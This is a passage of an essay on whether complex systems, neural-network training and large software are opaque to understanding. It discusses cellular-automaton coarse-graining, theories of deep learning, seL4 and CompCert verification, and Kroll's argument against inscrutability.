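Feedback can make a system easier to predict. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm, so the temperature and the heating affect each other. This feedback lets you predict the temperature without knowing how many people are in the room or how well the windows fit.

Stein and Raidl argue that feedback loops often prevent scientists from finding a useful formula for what each individual part of a system will do. They use the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey as an example. More prey means more food for the predators, whose numbers grow until they have eaten so many prey that they begin to starve, and then the prey recover. Each successful hunt changes the two populations, which in turn affect how likely the next hunt is to succeed. Without such a formula, scientists have to rely on computer simulations, which introduces the opacity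 Humphreys described.

That seems right about individual animals. But Stein and Raidl add in a note that it doesn't rule out a mathematical description of something coarser, such as the sizes of the two populations. The Lotka–Volterra model describes exactly that, with two short equations:

change in prey = prey × (a − b × predators)

change in predators = predators × (c × prey − d)

Over a full cycle each population ends where it began, so the brackets must average zero. The average number of predators is therefore a/b, and the average number of prey is d/c. If people fish both species at the same rate e, a falls to a − e and d rises to d + e, so on average there are fewer predators and more prey. Vito Volterra used this in the 1920s to explain why the share of sharks and other predators in Adriatic catches had risen during the First World War, when there was less fishing. Someone who has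 followed the argument can see why this surprising result holds without calculating the path of either population, so the model is intelligible, at least by de Regt's criterion.

### Systems with no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has a different reason for thinking that complex systems are hard for science to understand. Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a million days without calculating where it is on each day before that. A computationally irreducible system allows no such shortcut, so finding its state after a million steps takes about as long as working through all of them. Israeli and Goldenfeld write in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that Wolfram suggested such systems are at the root of our apparent inability to understand complex systems in nature.

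Much of his evidence comes from *elementary cellular automata*, which are rows of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Under rule 110, for example, a cell becomes black if it or its right-hand neighbour is black, unless all three cells are black.

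Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by what they do in the long run. In class 1 the row settles into a fixed state. Class 2 rules produce repeating or nested patterns, and class 3 rules produce patterns that look random. In class 4, which includes rule 110, small structures move across a regular background and interact in complicated ways. He conjectured that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible.

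He based the conjecture on numerical experiments, so for most of these rules it is an inference from failing to find shortcuts. Rule 110 is an exception because it can carry out any computation that a computer can, so questions about its long-run behaviour run into the halting problem. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of no other elementary rule that anyone had proved irreducible. They also found the definition of irreducibility imprecise, since it is often unclear how to compare the speeds of different kinds of computation.

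Even for rule 110, irreducibility limits how fast someone can get an exact answer. Anyone who knows the rule and the starting row can still explain why any cell is black at any step by pointing to the cells that made it so. For a cell a million steps down, that explanation would be too long for anyone to take in, and the interesting question is whether there is a shorter one that leaves out the details.

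### Coarse-graining the 256 rules

Physicists can describe Weinberg's glass of water by its temperature without following its molecules. This is *coarse-graining*, which means replacing a detailed description with a simpler one that keeps only some of the variables. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to do it for all 256 elementary rules. Their method works like this:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
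2. Choose a key that gives every possible block a single colour.
3. Take every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, run the original rule for N steps, and look up the colour of the middle block.
4. Check whether that colour depends only on the colours the three blocks started with. If it does, the block colours follow a rule of their own. If it doesn't, try another key or another block size.

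When the check succeeds, running the detailed system and then simplifying the output gives the same result as simplifying the starting row and then running the new rule. The simplified version is therefore exactly correct about everything it describes.

Rule 146, for example, turns a cell black if all three cells are black, or if the cell is white and exactly one of its neighbours is black. It is in class 3, and its patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells and coloured a block black only if all its cells were black. The block colours then follow rule 128, a very simple class 1 rule under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. This happens because rule 146 can produce three black cells in a row only from five black cells in a row, so every solid black stretch loses a cell at each end at every step.

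Israeli and Goldenfeld managed to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 rules, including some from each of the four classes. In their experiments, coarse-graining sometimes turned a complex rule into a simple one, but never the reverse.

### What the simpler descriptions leave out

Sometimes coarse-graining removes only differences that stop mattering after a few steps, so the resulting description keeps all of the original's lasting complexity. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* gives an example from rule 110, where 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks of 12 cells could be merged away. This saves some work but doesn't make the rule simple.

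To turn a complex rule into a simple one, they had to discard differences that do matter. If you change a small segment of the starting row under rule 146, the effects can spread without limit, but rule 128 takes no account of them if they never produce a solid black block. How good the simpler description is depends on what you wanted to know:

| System | Cells per block | What the simple description keeps | What it loses |
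|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 184, a model of one-lane traffic | 2 | whether a stretch of road is empty, flowing or jammed | the positions of individual cars |
| Rule 146 | 3 | solid black stretches | the random-looking detail |
| Rule 110 | 5 | whether a block reads white, black, white, black, white | everything else |
| A 14-colour automaton that can compute anything | 2 | three kinds of lasting structure | the more complicated details |

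The traffic description is useful because people usually want to know where the jams are rather than where every car is. The description of rule 146 is less useful because long black stretches are rare in a random row and soon disappear. After that, rule 128 gives a blank row while rule 146's random-looking pattern continues.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's simple description of rule 110, the only elementary rule they knew to be irreducible, gives almost no information. Rule 110 can never produce the pattern white, black, white, black, white, so if you colour that block black and every other block white, the row is white from then on. All anyone can predict from this version is that one small pattern won't appear, and Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that this is trivial. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) less carefully describes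 rule 110 as becoming a much simpler, predictable system, and *Prediction* (2010) has a similar description.

The 14-colour automaton is a better example, although the simple version is a rule that never changes anything. The automaton's designers had also left part of its rule table blank, and Israeli and Goldenfeld got the simple version by filling in the blanks themselves.

These experiments show that people can exactly predict some features of some irreducible systems, though not necessarily the features they care about. But Israeli and Goldenfeld allowed no errors, and most useful descriptions in science are approximate, so their method probably misses many descriptions that scientists would accept.

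### The sixteen rules that resisted

Israeli and Goldenfeld couldn't coarse-grain the other 16 rules, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour swaps. They wrote that they didn't know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. Rule 154 and its variants are in class 2, so the 16 rules don't all look complicated.

Their search could cover only small blocks thoroughly because there are so many possible keys. With two colours and blocks of seven cells, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and checking one every millisecond would take more than 10²⁷ years. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) wrote a program that abandons a whole family of keys as soon as the part they share leads to a contradiction. This let them search blocks of up to seven cells completely on a laptop, for cases in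 which the simpler rule is also one of the 256. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the 16 rules.

A complete search is much better evidence than an incomplete one because it misses nothing among the blocks and rules it covers, so Song and Grochow have settled the question for those. But their search doesn't rule out coarse-grainings that use blocks of eight cells or simpler descriptions with more colours. Their program also missed coarse-grainings for four other rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld had simplified, presumably because those need larger blocks. Nobody had a general way to prove that a rule has no coarse-graining at any size, and Song and Grochow left open whether the 16 rules have a coarse-graining.

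Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale, but they haven't proved it. In their experiments, rule tables with shorter descriptions were more often possible to simplify. The table of results for large blocks is enormous, but it can be described as "run the original rule N times", so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny for its size. Even if they are right, the simplification may be nearly empty, like the one they found for rule 110. That kind requires only that the rule never produces some particular block, which becomes more likely as blocks get larger.

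### Parts that mostly keep to themselves

Whether a system has a useful simple description may depend on how it is put together. The economist Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that many complex systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that their parts form groups that interact strongly within themselves but only weakly with each other.

He imagined a building with thick outer walls, ordinary walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out very uneven, they soon even out within each room but take much longer to even out between rooms. So you can study one room over a few minutes without considering the others, and over a few hours you can ignore the cubicles and use one temperature for each room.

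A complex system takes much less work to study if its parts form groups that affect one another only as wholes. If any two of 1,000 parts could affect each other, there would be 499,500 pairs to consider. If the parts form 100 such groups of ten, there are 4,500 pairs of parts within groups and 4,950 pairs of groups, or 9,450 in all.

But not every system has to have this structure. Herbert Simon himself suggested that if there are important complex systems without it, they may largely escape our observation and understanding. The systems scientists already understand are therefore a biased sample, and we can't infer from them that the next system will be as neatly separable into parts. Scientists have to examine each system to find out whether it is.

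### Hayek on predicting patterns

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that in complex fields such as economics and biology, people can predict only patterns, not particular events. His example in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964) was evolution. Darwin's theory can't predict which species will exist in a million years, but it rules out many possibilities. If horses suddenly began to give birth to foals with wings, that would be strong evidence against it. A theory that predicts only patterns can therefore still be tested, and it can explain a good deal.

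Hayek's reason was that particular events in these fields depend on more facts than anyone could gather. A price, for example, depends on what millions of people know and want. This is a good reason to be cautious about predicting next year's prices, but how far it applies depends on which facts people can collect. Two centuries ago, meteorologists could describe the usual pattern of the seasons but could not forecast the weather on a particular day. Now they can do both, with the help of satellites and computers.

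His reason applies even less to neural networks. Their developers can look up every weight, every training example and every change that training made.

### Is training a neural network too complex to understand?

Training is therefore a useful test of whether complexity alone prevents understanding. Stein and Raidl think complexity contributes to what they call *learning opacity*, our not understanding how the weights change during training. They distinguish this from not knowing why a trained network gives the answers it does. They find all the usual marks of complexity in training and conclude that some of the opacity of machine learning may be irreducible.

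They accept that anyone with the code, the data and the settings has a completely accurate description of the training process. But they object that even experts often can't predict roughly how training will go without running it. Being able to make such predictions is close to de Regt's criterion for intelligibility.

Stein and Raidl's evidence for sensitivity is about how programmers choose the random starting weights. In one experiment they cite, a network learned when the weights came from one bell curve but failed to learn when they came from a bell curve of a different width. In another, changing the range of the starting weights changed the error rate on new examples by up to 12 per cent. They admit that it is debatable whether these changes to the weights are small. Unlike the change from 0.51 to 0.52, these changes alter the typical size of all the weights at once.

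Researchers also understand fairly well why the size of the starting weights matters. In a unit with n inputs and random weights, positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the total is typically about √n times the size of one term. To keep the total from growing or shrinking with n, programmers make the weights about 1/√n in size, which is 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. If each unit also replaces negative totals with zero, the signal's average square falls by about half at every layer. After 30 layers, only about a billionth of it is left, unless programmers make the starting weights slightly larger to compensate. Someone who knows this can predict that a deep network will hardly learn if its starting weights are too small.

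Stein and Raidl's evidence about training data is stronger. In a 2017 experiment by Koh and Liang, imperceptibly changing one training image reversed a trained system's answers on 16 of 30 test images. Koh and Liang found the change by calculating how a training image's pixels affect later answers, so people with the right tools could predict the effect, though nobody could have done so by looking at the image. The order of the examples matters too. In another experiment, how well a network learned to recognise shapes depended on whether, and for how long, it was trained on regular shapes such as squares and circles before more varied ones.

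Feedback is part of the training method itself. If η is the *learning rate*, which controls how much the software changes the weights at each step, the new value of a weight w is

w − η × (slope of the error with respect to w)

The slope for each weight depends on all the other weights, so changing one weight can alter the slopes for the rest. Stein and Raidl think this may be why nobody has a useful formula for how the individual weights of a realistic network change. Researchers rely on experiments instead, which brings problems such as biased designs, vague concepts and statistical tests whose assumptions don't hold. Better experiments could reduce these problems.

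Stein and Raidl's argument is weakest at the end, where they claim that sensitivity and feedback are essential to how networks learn, so removing them would fundamentally change machine learning. This shows that the features are permanent, but the opacity may not be. The logistic map with r = 4 will always be sensitive too, yet people understand it. To show that the opacity is irreducible, they would need a reason to think that nobody can find a description of training that avoids the difficulty.

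### The case for a theory of learning

Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers are already finding such descriptions. They expect a theory that resembles the physics of gases, which deals with pressure and temperature rather than single molecules. This theory, which they call *learning mechanics*, would predict the average behaviour of training rather than follow every weight in a large network, which they consider "all but hopeless".

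One example is how sharply a network's error curves. Suppose a network has a single weight w and its error is ½sw², where the *sharpness* s measures the curvature. The slope is sw, so each training step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηs. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a sharpness of 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w overshoots zero but gets closer to it. With a sharpness of 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so w overshoots and ends up further from zero. The dividing line is a sharpness of 2/η, which is 20 here.

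A real network has many weights, and its sharpness is the curvature in the most curved direction. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on small photographs, using all the examples at every step. Sharpness rose to about 2/η, the level at which training should become unstable, and then stayed at or just above it. When they changed the learning rate, η, the level changed with it.

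Later work explained why training doesn't diverge. When sharpness passes the limit, the weights swing back and forth in the steep direction. In a real network the curvature varies from place to place, and the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. This feedback works much like a thermostat set to 2/η. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues described training as a smooth average path with swings around it, and their predictions of the path closely matched what real networks did. Simon and colleagues admit that no one has yet explained quantitatively why sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks. The account also needs extending to the more common way of training, in which each step uses only a small random batch of examples.

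Their other main example has saved engineers money. The best learning rate normally falls as a network gets wider (has more units per layer). Engineers can find a good rate by trying many, but that is too expensive for the largest networks.

A learning rate that suits a narrow network can be much too high for a wide one. Suppose that training changes each of a unit's weights by 0.01 and that every input is 1 or −1. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects can add up, changing the unit's total by 1 with 100 inputs and by 100 with 10,000. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, and the total would change by only about 0.1 with 100 inputs and about 1 with 10,000.

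Greg Yang and colleagues wrote the learning rate as η₀ × widthᶜ and worked out which powers c, for the learning rate and similar settings, let a network learn as its width goes to infinity. Some choices make training diverge or have no effect. Others let the network fit its examples but leave its internal features unchanged. In the remaining case, the features change with training, as they do in useful networks. When they trained language models of different widths this way on Wikipedia text, the best η₀ was nearly the same at every width. With the usual settings, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider. Engineers can therefore tune a small, cheap model and use the result for a large one.

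Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully explain this success. It concerns the limit of infinite width, but real networks have finite width. The method is useful only because the best settings stop changing at fairly small widths, and researchers have only begun to explain why.

### "Surely we would have found it by now"

Simon and colleagues also answer the objection that able researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades and would have found one if it existed. They reply that large, successful networks are recent and that some regularities became visible only in the last few years. Researchers from physics, neuroscience and other fields have joined the search, and most major sciences took decades to develop.

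These are good reasons to think that earlier searches were likely to miss a theory even if one existed. People who had never seen a large network could hardly have explained how one learns, and newcomers with different training make the later searches more independent of the earlier ones. So the lack of a theory is weak evidence that none is possible. But these reasons don't establish the claim in the paper's title that there will be one. To support that claim, Simon and colleagues have to rely on what researchers have already found.

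That evidence includes only selected successes. The researchers who present it say that most large-scale measurements of networks don't seem to follow any simple law. If researchers examine enough quantities, a few will seem to follow one by chance. This is less of a worry for the two results above, because researchers used them to make predictions and then tested those predictions on real networks.

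Even sympathetic critics think the title promises too much. They object that the theory has mostly explained what people had already observed, and that people can also find the rules for wide networks, its best practical success, by trial and error or with much simpler models. Other sceptics think the missing theory is about data, since a network can learn only what its examples contain. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary, but think a theory of training is too.

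Such a theory would also be limited in what it could explain. A doctor could not learn from the sharpness of the hospital's network whether it sorts moles by colour or outline. Simon and colleagues accept this, and compare their subject to physics and the study of a trained network's internal mechanisms to biology.

### How far the two papers disagree

There is almost no disagreement about individual weights. Stein and Raidl say that researchers have no useful theory of how these weights change in realistic networks, and Simon and colleagues don't expect one for large networks. Both papers cite Cohen and colleagues (2025), but Stein and Raidl use that work to show how hard it is to describe training in detail, while Simon and colleagues use it to show how well an average description can work.

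Stein and Raidl also leave room for such descriptions, suggesting that finding the right level of coarse-graining may be a promising way to simplify machine learning. This is hard to reconcile with their remark, a few lines earlier, that the search for ways to reduce opacity "might be a pipe dream" unless people build interpretable systems from the outset.

The papers disagree about how much people can know before they train a network. Stein and Raidl say that there are very few principled guidelines for choosing the starting weights, and that people often have to guess settings in general. Simon and colleagues think that researchers can work out what each setting does, and the results on sharpness and width support this view for a few important settings. But they say that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error. Stein and Raidl therefore seem right about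 much of present practice, but they haven't shown that practice must stay this way.

The errors of large language models provide a good test of whether a theory of average behaviour can explain training as well as summarize it. As developers increase the size of a model, the amount of data or the computing power, the error falls along a smooth curve called a power law. Researchers can measure how steep the curve is and extend it to larger models, but they can't yet calculate the steepness in advance from the data and the design of the network. Simon and colleagues expect progress on this within a decade. If researchers learn to calculate the steepness reliably for new kinds of data, it will be strong evidence that such a theory can explain training.

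## Is the opacity of software a fact of nature or a choice?

Programmers decide what the parts of ordinary software are, what each part does and how the parts affect one another, whereas nobody picks the individual weights of a trained neural network. If nobody can understand an ordinary program, the reason may be how people built it rather than a limit on what anyone could know.

### A prediction about proofs

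To *verify* a program is to prove mathematically that it does what its specification requires for every input, whereas testing only shows what it does with particular inputs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that verification was "bound to fail", and wrote of "the basic impossibility of verifying any system large enough" to do real work.

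Their main argument was about trust. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to colleagues, use the theorem and connect it with other results, and they find mistakes along the way. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. But verifying even a small program can take dozens of tedious pages. De Millo and his co-authors thought nobody would read such proofs, so people could only believe them blindly. They didn't think automatic checkers would help, because every large program is imperfect and the checker would always answer "NOT VERIFIED".

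They also doubted that real programs stay the same long enough for proofs about them to be useful. The specification of a payroll program for the French railways had to cover more than 3,000 pay rates, and such specifications change constantly. They saw no reason to think a proof about one version would help with another that differed by a single line.

Finally, they pointed out that nobody had verified a single working system, so it seemed doubtful that anyone would ever verify many. This argument relies on a failed search, and the search had been short. The first proof about a compiler appeared in 1967 and covered only arithmetic expressions, according to Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*. Researchers in the 1970s had slow computers and primitive tools, so they were likely to fail even if verification was possible.

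De Millo and colleagues conceded at the end that they might be "wholly wrong", and asked only that researchers not restrict themselves to verification. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* later that year. In a comment on the exchange, he says they made some excellent observations but contrasted a sensible engineering approach that ignored verification with a view of verification held only by its most naive supporters, of whom there were, unfortunately, quite a few.

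### A verified kernel and a verified compiler

Thirty years later, a team at the Australian research centre NICTA proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system *kernel* written in the programming language C, always follows its specification (*seL4*, 2010). A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart, so a fault in it can damage anything on the computer.

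They used three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one specifies what the kernel does but not how. For example, it lets the kernel choose any ready task to run next. The middle description specifies that the kernel chooses by searching queues in order of priority. The third is the C code. The team proved that the middle description allows everything the C code does, and that the abstract description allows everything the middle one allows. A programmer can therefore work out what the kernel will do from the abstract description, without the details of the code.

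Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a *compiler*, a program that translates code people write into instructions for a processor. It translates a large subset of C in 14 steps, and Leroy proved that each step preserves what the program does.

| | seL4 | CompCert, as first described |
|---|---|---|
| What is verified | 7,500 of 8,700 lines of C | the translation from simplified C to processor instructions |
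| Size of the formal work | 200,000 lines | 42,000 lines, including the compiler itself |
| Effort | about 20 person-years for the proof, 9 of them on tools and libraries | about 3 person-years |
| What people still had to trust | the compiler, 600 lines of low-level code, start-up code and hardware | the parser, assembler and linker, the definitions of both languages, and the tools used for the proof |

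CompCert has grown since then. Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* gives about 100,000 lines and six person-years as of 2018.

The proofs revealed faults that testing had missed. When the seL4 team compared the C code with the middle description, they found 160 bugs, only 16 of which had also turned up in testing, early use or automatic analysis. Other researchers tested compilers on randomly generated programs. According to seL4's website, as of early 2011 the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they couldn't find any errors that produced wrong code, despite using about six years of computing time to look for them.

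CompCert also shows how a designer can work around a part that is hard to analyse. One step assigns the program's values to the processor's few *registers*, or fast storage slots, and two values needed at the same time must not share a register. The method Leroy used for this step is hard to prove correct, so he instead wrote a simple checker, proved the checker correct, and made it inspect every assignment. If it finds a mistake, the compiler stops.

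### How much of the prediction survives

These two systems refute the claim that verifying real software is impossible. They also weaken the argument about trust. Nobody on the seL4 team could keep the whole proof in mind, and Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, estimates that it would fill about 3,500 printed pages. But nobody has to read it all, because a computer checks every step. The part of the software that does this checking is small, and anyone who doubted it could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines.

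De Millo and colleagues were partly right about the effort that changes require. The *seL4* team needed less than a person-week to re-verify the kernel after adding a command that combined several existing ones. Another change affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year, because it broke assumptions that the rest of the kernel relied on. That was still only 17 per cent of the original effort, so the old proof had helped a great deal.

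They were also right that a proof can't show that the specification is what people want. seL4 is also tiny by the standards of modern software. Its team expected a similar kernel to take six person-years to verify, or one for every 1,250 lines. At that rate a system of ten million lines would take 8,000 person-years, and probably more, since large programs have more parts that can interfere with one another. Better tools would reduce the figure, but for now programs often go unverified because nobody has paid for the work.

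The list of assumptions has changed too. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that on some processors an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output, so people no longer have to trust the compiler. They still have to trust the hardware and some low-level code, and make sure that devices able to write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak also ignores leaks through timing. Because these gaps are known and listed, they are much easier to investigate than a general worry that something in the kernel might be wrong.

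Someone can verify that a program meets its specification without understanding the program. They could run the checker on the seL4 proof, see that it passes, and know nothing about how the kernel works. The abstract description helps people understand the kernel more because they can reason with it. The proof guarantees that their conclusions hold for the code as long as the proof's assumptions do.

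### The understanding in programmers' heads

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) says that the main product of programming is a *theory* that is in the programmers' minds and isn't written down anywhere, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory of something can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of code deals with, why it is written as it is, and how best to change it.

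In the first of Naur's two examples, one group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full code, extensive documentation and the first group's advice, but several of their main proposals were patches that would have ruined the design. The first group saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives that used what was already there. About ten years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without such advice, its original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

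The second example is a program of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it for years and relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code. Those who ran it at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily solve.

On Naur's account, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, but nobody can change it intelligently. To revive it, a new team has to rebuild the theory. A program can therefore become one that nobody understands because people retired or resigned, even though its code hasn't changed.

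Naur also says that this knowledge "could not, in principle, be expressed in terms of rules". He argues that programmers have to recognise how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and that nobody can state criteria for such resemblances, any more than for resemblances between faces or tunes. But his two cases show only that two sets of documents weren't enough, and better ones might have been. The seL4 team wrote down about 80 *invariants*, facts about the kernel that must always be true, such as that no two objects overlap in memory. Establishing them took most of the work in the first stage of the proof. So programmers can record much of their knowledge of why a program works if they have the time and a reason to. It is harder to recover from a proof why they preferred one design to another.

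### Too many paths to test

John Symons and Jack Horner's point that large programs have too many paths to test gives a different reason for thinking that software can escape people's knowledge. A *path* is one route through the program's choices. If a program reaches 60 two-way choices one after another, and they don't depend on one another, the number of paths is

2⁶⁰ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸

A computer that ran a million paths a second would need about 36,500 years to run them all. Symons and Horner add that testing a sample doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how the errors are distributed. An engineer who tests a few beams from a batch can assume the others are similar, but two paths that differ in a single choice may behave quite differently.

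This is a good argument against inferring that untested paths are safe because similar ones passed their tests, but it doesn't rule out statistics altogether. Suppose testers choose a million runs at random from the situations in which people will use the program, and can tell whether each result is correct. If all the results are correct, they can be 95 per cent confident that the program fails in fewer than about three runs in a million, however the faults are distributed. The harder problem in science is recognising a wrong result, since researchers often use a simulation because they don't know the right one.

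Even testing every path through a program once can miss errors. *seL4* gives the example of a program that divides x by y if x is less than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Tests with x = 4, y = 2 and with x = 8, y = 16 cover both paths without an error. But the program divides by zero on the second path when x = 0 and y = −1, and on the first when x = −1 and y = 0. The proof about the kernel covers cases like these without running them.

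In *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* (2015), Julian Newman blames the opacity of simulations on poor engineering, not on their size or human limits. Good engineers divide a program into modules that people can examine separately, and they specify what each module receives from the others and returns to them.

Suppose the 60 choices are divided among six modules with ten in each. Every module has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, so the six of them need only

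6 × 1,024 = 6,144 checks

At one check a second, that takes less than two hours. Somebody also has to show that the program will give the right results if all six modules meet their specifications, but that involves reasoning about only six things.

The saving depends on the modules affecting one another only in the ways their interfaces specify. Suppose each module's behaviour also depends on five yes-or-no values in shared memory, one left by each of the other modules. Each module now depends on 15 yes-or-no values, so it needs 2¹⁵ = 32,768 checks, and the six need 196,608 in all, which is still manageable. But if a module's behaviour can depend on every choice made in the other five, checking that one module means trying all 1.15 × 10¹⁸ combinations.

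### Climate models that nobody can take apart

Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg think that large climate models fail this condition. When such a model doesn't match the observations, they argue, scientists can't find out which of its assumptions is to blame, so they have to accept or reject the model as a whole. They give three reasons:

1. The modules for the atmosphere, oceans and other parts of the climate interact continually, so it is hard to define clean boundaries between them.
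2. Programmers make the parts work together with *kludges*, improvised pieces of code that nobody fully understands.
3. New models inherit features from older ones, and these features become very hard to change.

Newman thinks all three are familiar engineering failures. In his view, modules without clean boundaries show that the developers never defined a clear design. Programmers call the result *technical debt*, because a shortcut that saves time now creates more work later through errors and maintenance. He cites a study by Li and colleagues of a commercial system that went through six releases in 17 years. Faults involving more than one component took over 20 times as many changes to correct as other faults, and were six to eight times as likely to survive into the next release. About 80 per cent of these multi-component faults were concentrated in 20 per cent of the components, and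 the same components tended to remain trouble spots from one release to the next. So the design of a program, and not only its size, affects how hard it is to correct.

He also describes climate models that fail to conserve energy, apparently because their developers joined an ocean model and an atmosphere model that used different grids and coastlines. The developers then adjusted the combined model to compensate, which made it even harder to tell what each part contributed. Better planning could have prevented this.

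But Newman's explanation doesn't cover everything. Clouds affect the temperature of the sea, which affects evaporation, which affects clouds. A faithful model has to include loops like this, and no interface can remove them. A model whose code meets every specification might still give the right average temperature only because an error about clouds cancels one about the oceans, and scientists could struggle to discover this. Some evidence also suggests that the coding isn't especially bad. Pipitone and Easterbrook counted known defects in three climate models and found that the models compared well with three open-source programs, although they warned that climate modellers may record defects differently.

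Durán and Formanek object that good engineering also creates opacity. Programmers deliberately hide the details of one module from people who work on another, so that those people can use the module without knowing how it works. This is true, but anyone with access to the code can look up the hidden details when they matter. No single programmer will know everything about the program at once, but the team can find out any particular thing about it. This is only the weaker kind of opacity that Humphreys defined, which people can remove piece by piece.

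Lenhard and Winsberg therefore seem right about many existing climate models, and Newman seems right that some of their opacity was avoidable. Neither side has shown how much opacity would remain in a model that excellent engineers built from scratch. Nobody has run that experiment, because such models take decades to develop.

### Kroll's "fallacy of inscrutability"

Joshua Kroll makes a broader claim, which includes machine learning. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that "no system is wholly inscrutable" and that people who call software a black box are making a category error. His argument runs roughly as follows:

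1. People build or operate every software system for some purpose.
2. Those who put it to use have decided, at least informally, that it is good enough for that purpose.
3. They therefore have reasons for the decision, which other people can examine. They can ask what the requirements were, who chose them and which alternatives the designers rejected.
4. Other people can also study what goes into the system, what comes out and what happens as a result.
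5. If outsiders still can't understand the system, this is because the people who control it designed it badly or won't share what they know.

Kroll calls the knowledge in the third step *intensional* and the knowledge in the fourth *extensional*, terms he borrows from logic. An intensional definition of a collection gives a rule for what belongs in it, and an extensional one lists its members.

The extensional method can explain a good deal. COMPAS is a program American courts use to estimate how likely people are to be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores with later arrests and found that COMPAS wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Mathematicians then showed that some such gap is unavoidable if a score means the same thing for both groups and one group has a higher arrest rate.

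A made-up example shows why. Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people, 60 per cent of those rated high-risk are arrested again, as are 20 per cent of those rated low-risk. If 400 people in the first group are arrested again, the program must have rated 500 high-risk, since 60 per cent of 500 plus 20 per cent of the other 500 is 400. It therefore wrongly rated 200 of the 600 people who weren't arrested again as high-risk, or 33 per cent. If 300 people in the second group are arrested again, the program must have rated 250 high-risk, including 100 of the 700 who weren't arrested again, or 14 per cent. A given rating corresponds to the same chance of rearrest in both groups, but among people who aren't arrested again, those in the first group are more than twice as likely to have been rated high-risk.

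This explains an important fact about COMPAS without any knowledge of its formula. It doesn't explain why a particular person got a particular score.

### What Kroll changes, and what he concedes

Kroll's argument works partly because he changes what counts as understanding. Someone who says nobody can understand a neural network usually means nobody can explain how it gets from an input to its output. Kroll replies that people can find out what the network is for, why its owners trust it and how well it works. He considers this a better standard, because "a focus on machinery" hides the question of who has power over whom. He may be right that this is often the more useful question. But a person could know everything on his list about the hospital's mole-sorting network, including its purpose, training photographs and error rates, and still fail the doctor's two tests, so her claim and Kroll's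 can both be true.

His own concessions support the same conclusion. "That is not to say that all systems are of necessity understandable", he writes, since people often apply learning methods to data without thinking about what the result should capture. He grants that these methods are generally "difficult to understand at a mechanistic level", that audits aren't guaranteed to reveal how a system works, and that how to test the insides of machine-learning systems is "far from settled". These remarks are hard to reconcile with the claim in his abstract that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms. He also says that information about design decisions is always available, yet he calls badly documented projects "remarkably common". If Naur is right, some of that information is lost when the programmers leave.

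Kroll answers that using a system nobody understands is still a choice, and in many cases malpractice. He seems right about responsibility, since a hospital that buys an opaque network is responsible for buying it. But someone can choose to use a system without choosing its properties, just as someone who builds a house on a flood plain doesn't choose for the river to flood. Kroll also points out that complex aircraft systems come with strong guarantees of safety, but those guarantees don't explain how the systems work.

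Designers of ordinary software can usually choose to make it clearer. They can avoid the limits that Rice's theorem places on checking every possible program by leaving out features that are hard to analyse. The seL4 team wrote the kernel for a single processor and avoided several features of C because they would have made the proof harder. The opacity of machine learning is a choice in the same sense only if the developers could have used something clearer that worked about as well.

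### Could they have used a clearer model?

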